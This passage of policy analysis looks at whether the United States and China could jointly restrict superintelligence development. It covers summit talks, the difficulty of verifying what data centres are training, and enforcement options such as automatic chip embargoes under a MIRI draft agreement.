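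By late November, neither government had reported any commitment to restrict AI development. The talks covered incidents, testing and military use, and a government can cooperate on all three while trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can. Chinese advisers continued to oppose a slowdown. At a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

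The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December, where Trump expects to meet Xi for the fourth time since May (Dnews, *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*). Stan reported that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress is more likely to come from the private meeting than from the summit.

Even modest talks could make later cooperation easier. If the coalition ever attacked a holdout's data centre, a working channel would let the attacker assure the other founder that it was not a target. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed with Britain that August to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. But the NPT took another five years, and the 1963 agreements followed a crisis that had badly frightened both superpowers.

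### What they would have to agree on

Joint enforcement depends most on whether American and Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence endangers their own countries, whoever builds it. They have moved partway toward this view. Xi talks about human control, and an updated Chinese safety framework warns that AI could develop beyond people's ability to control it, according to Mint. Trump joked in November that superintelligence "may be too super". But the danger Bessent described was attackers using Chinese models to break into computers, and his answer was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that thinks this way will want to win the race to superintelligence rather than stop it.

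Each government would also need to be confident that the other was complying. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, each could count the other's silos by satellite. Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is training, so American and Chinese inspectors would need access to some of the most secret sites in both countries.

The two countries have not yet made much simpler arrangements work. The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. Each also has reasons to expect the other to cheat. Washington accuses Chinese companies of smuggling chips, and Beijing suspects that American talk of safety is meant to keep China behind.

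Nothing reported from the three summits suggests that the United States and China have discussed how to treat allies. They might start by agreeing that each is responsible for its own partners, as the United States and the Soviet Union were when they pushed West Germany and North Korea, respectively, to join the NPT. The United States would then have to secure inspections in Israel and the Gulf, and China in Russia. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen, which is a start, but they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

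Taiwan does not fit this division, because both founders claim an interest in it and neither would leave it to the other. Growing rivalry between the great powers is making cooperation harder even over nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that it is eroding the non-proliferation regime that earlier superpower cooperation supported.

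Finally, the founders would need a way to act when one of them refused. Under MIRI's draft, either founder can block the agreement's Executive Council, but any party may still take protective action without a vote. If the United States did this against a Russian project that China was protecting, it could stop the project but cause China to leave the agreement.

Automatic penalties would be safer. If members had to stop selling chips to any state that turned inspectors away, and could resume only when the United States and China both agreed, a Chinese veto would keep a penalty on Russia in place instead of blocking it. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked this way, but Russia and China refused to accept the restored sanctions. An automatic chip embargo would also fail if either founder ignored it. The United States could enforce it alone against a state that relied on Nvidia chips,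 but not against one that Huawei was willing to supply.
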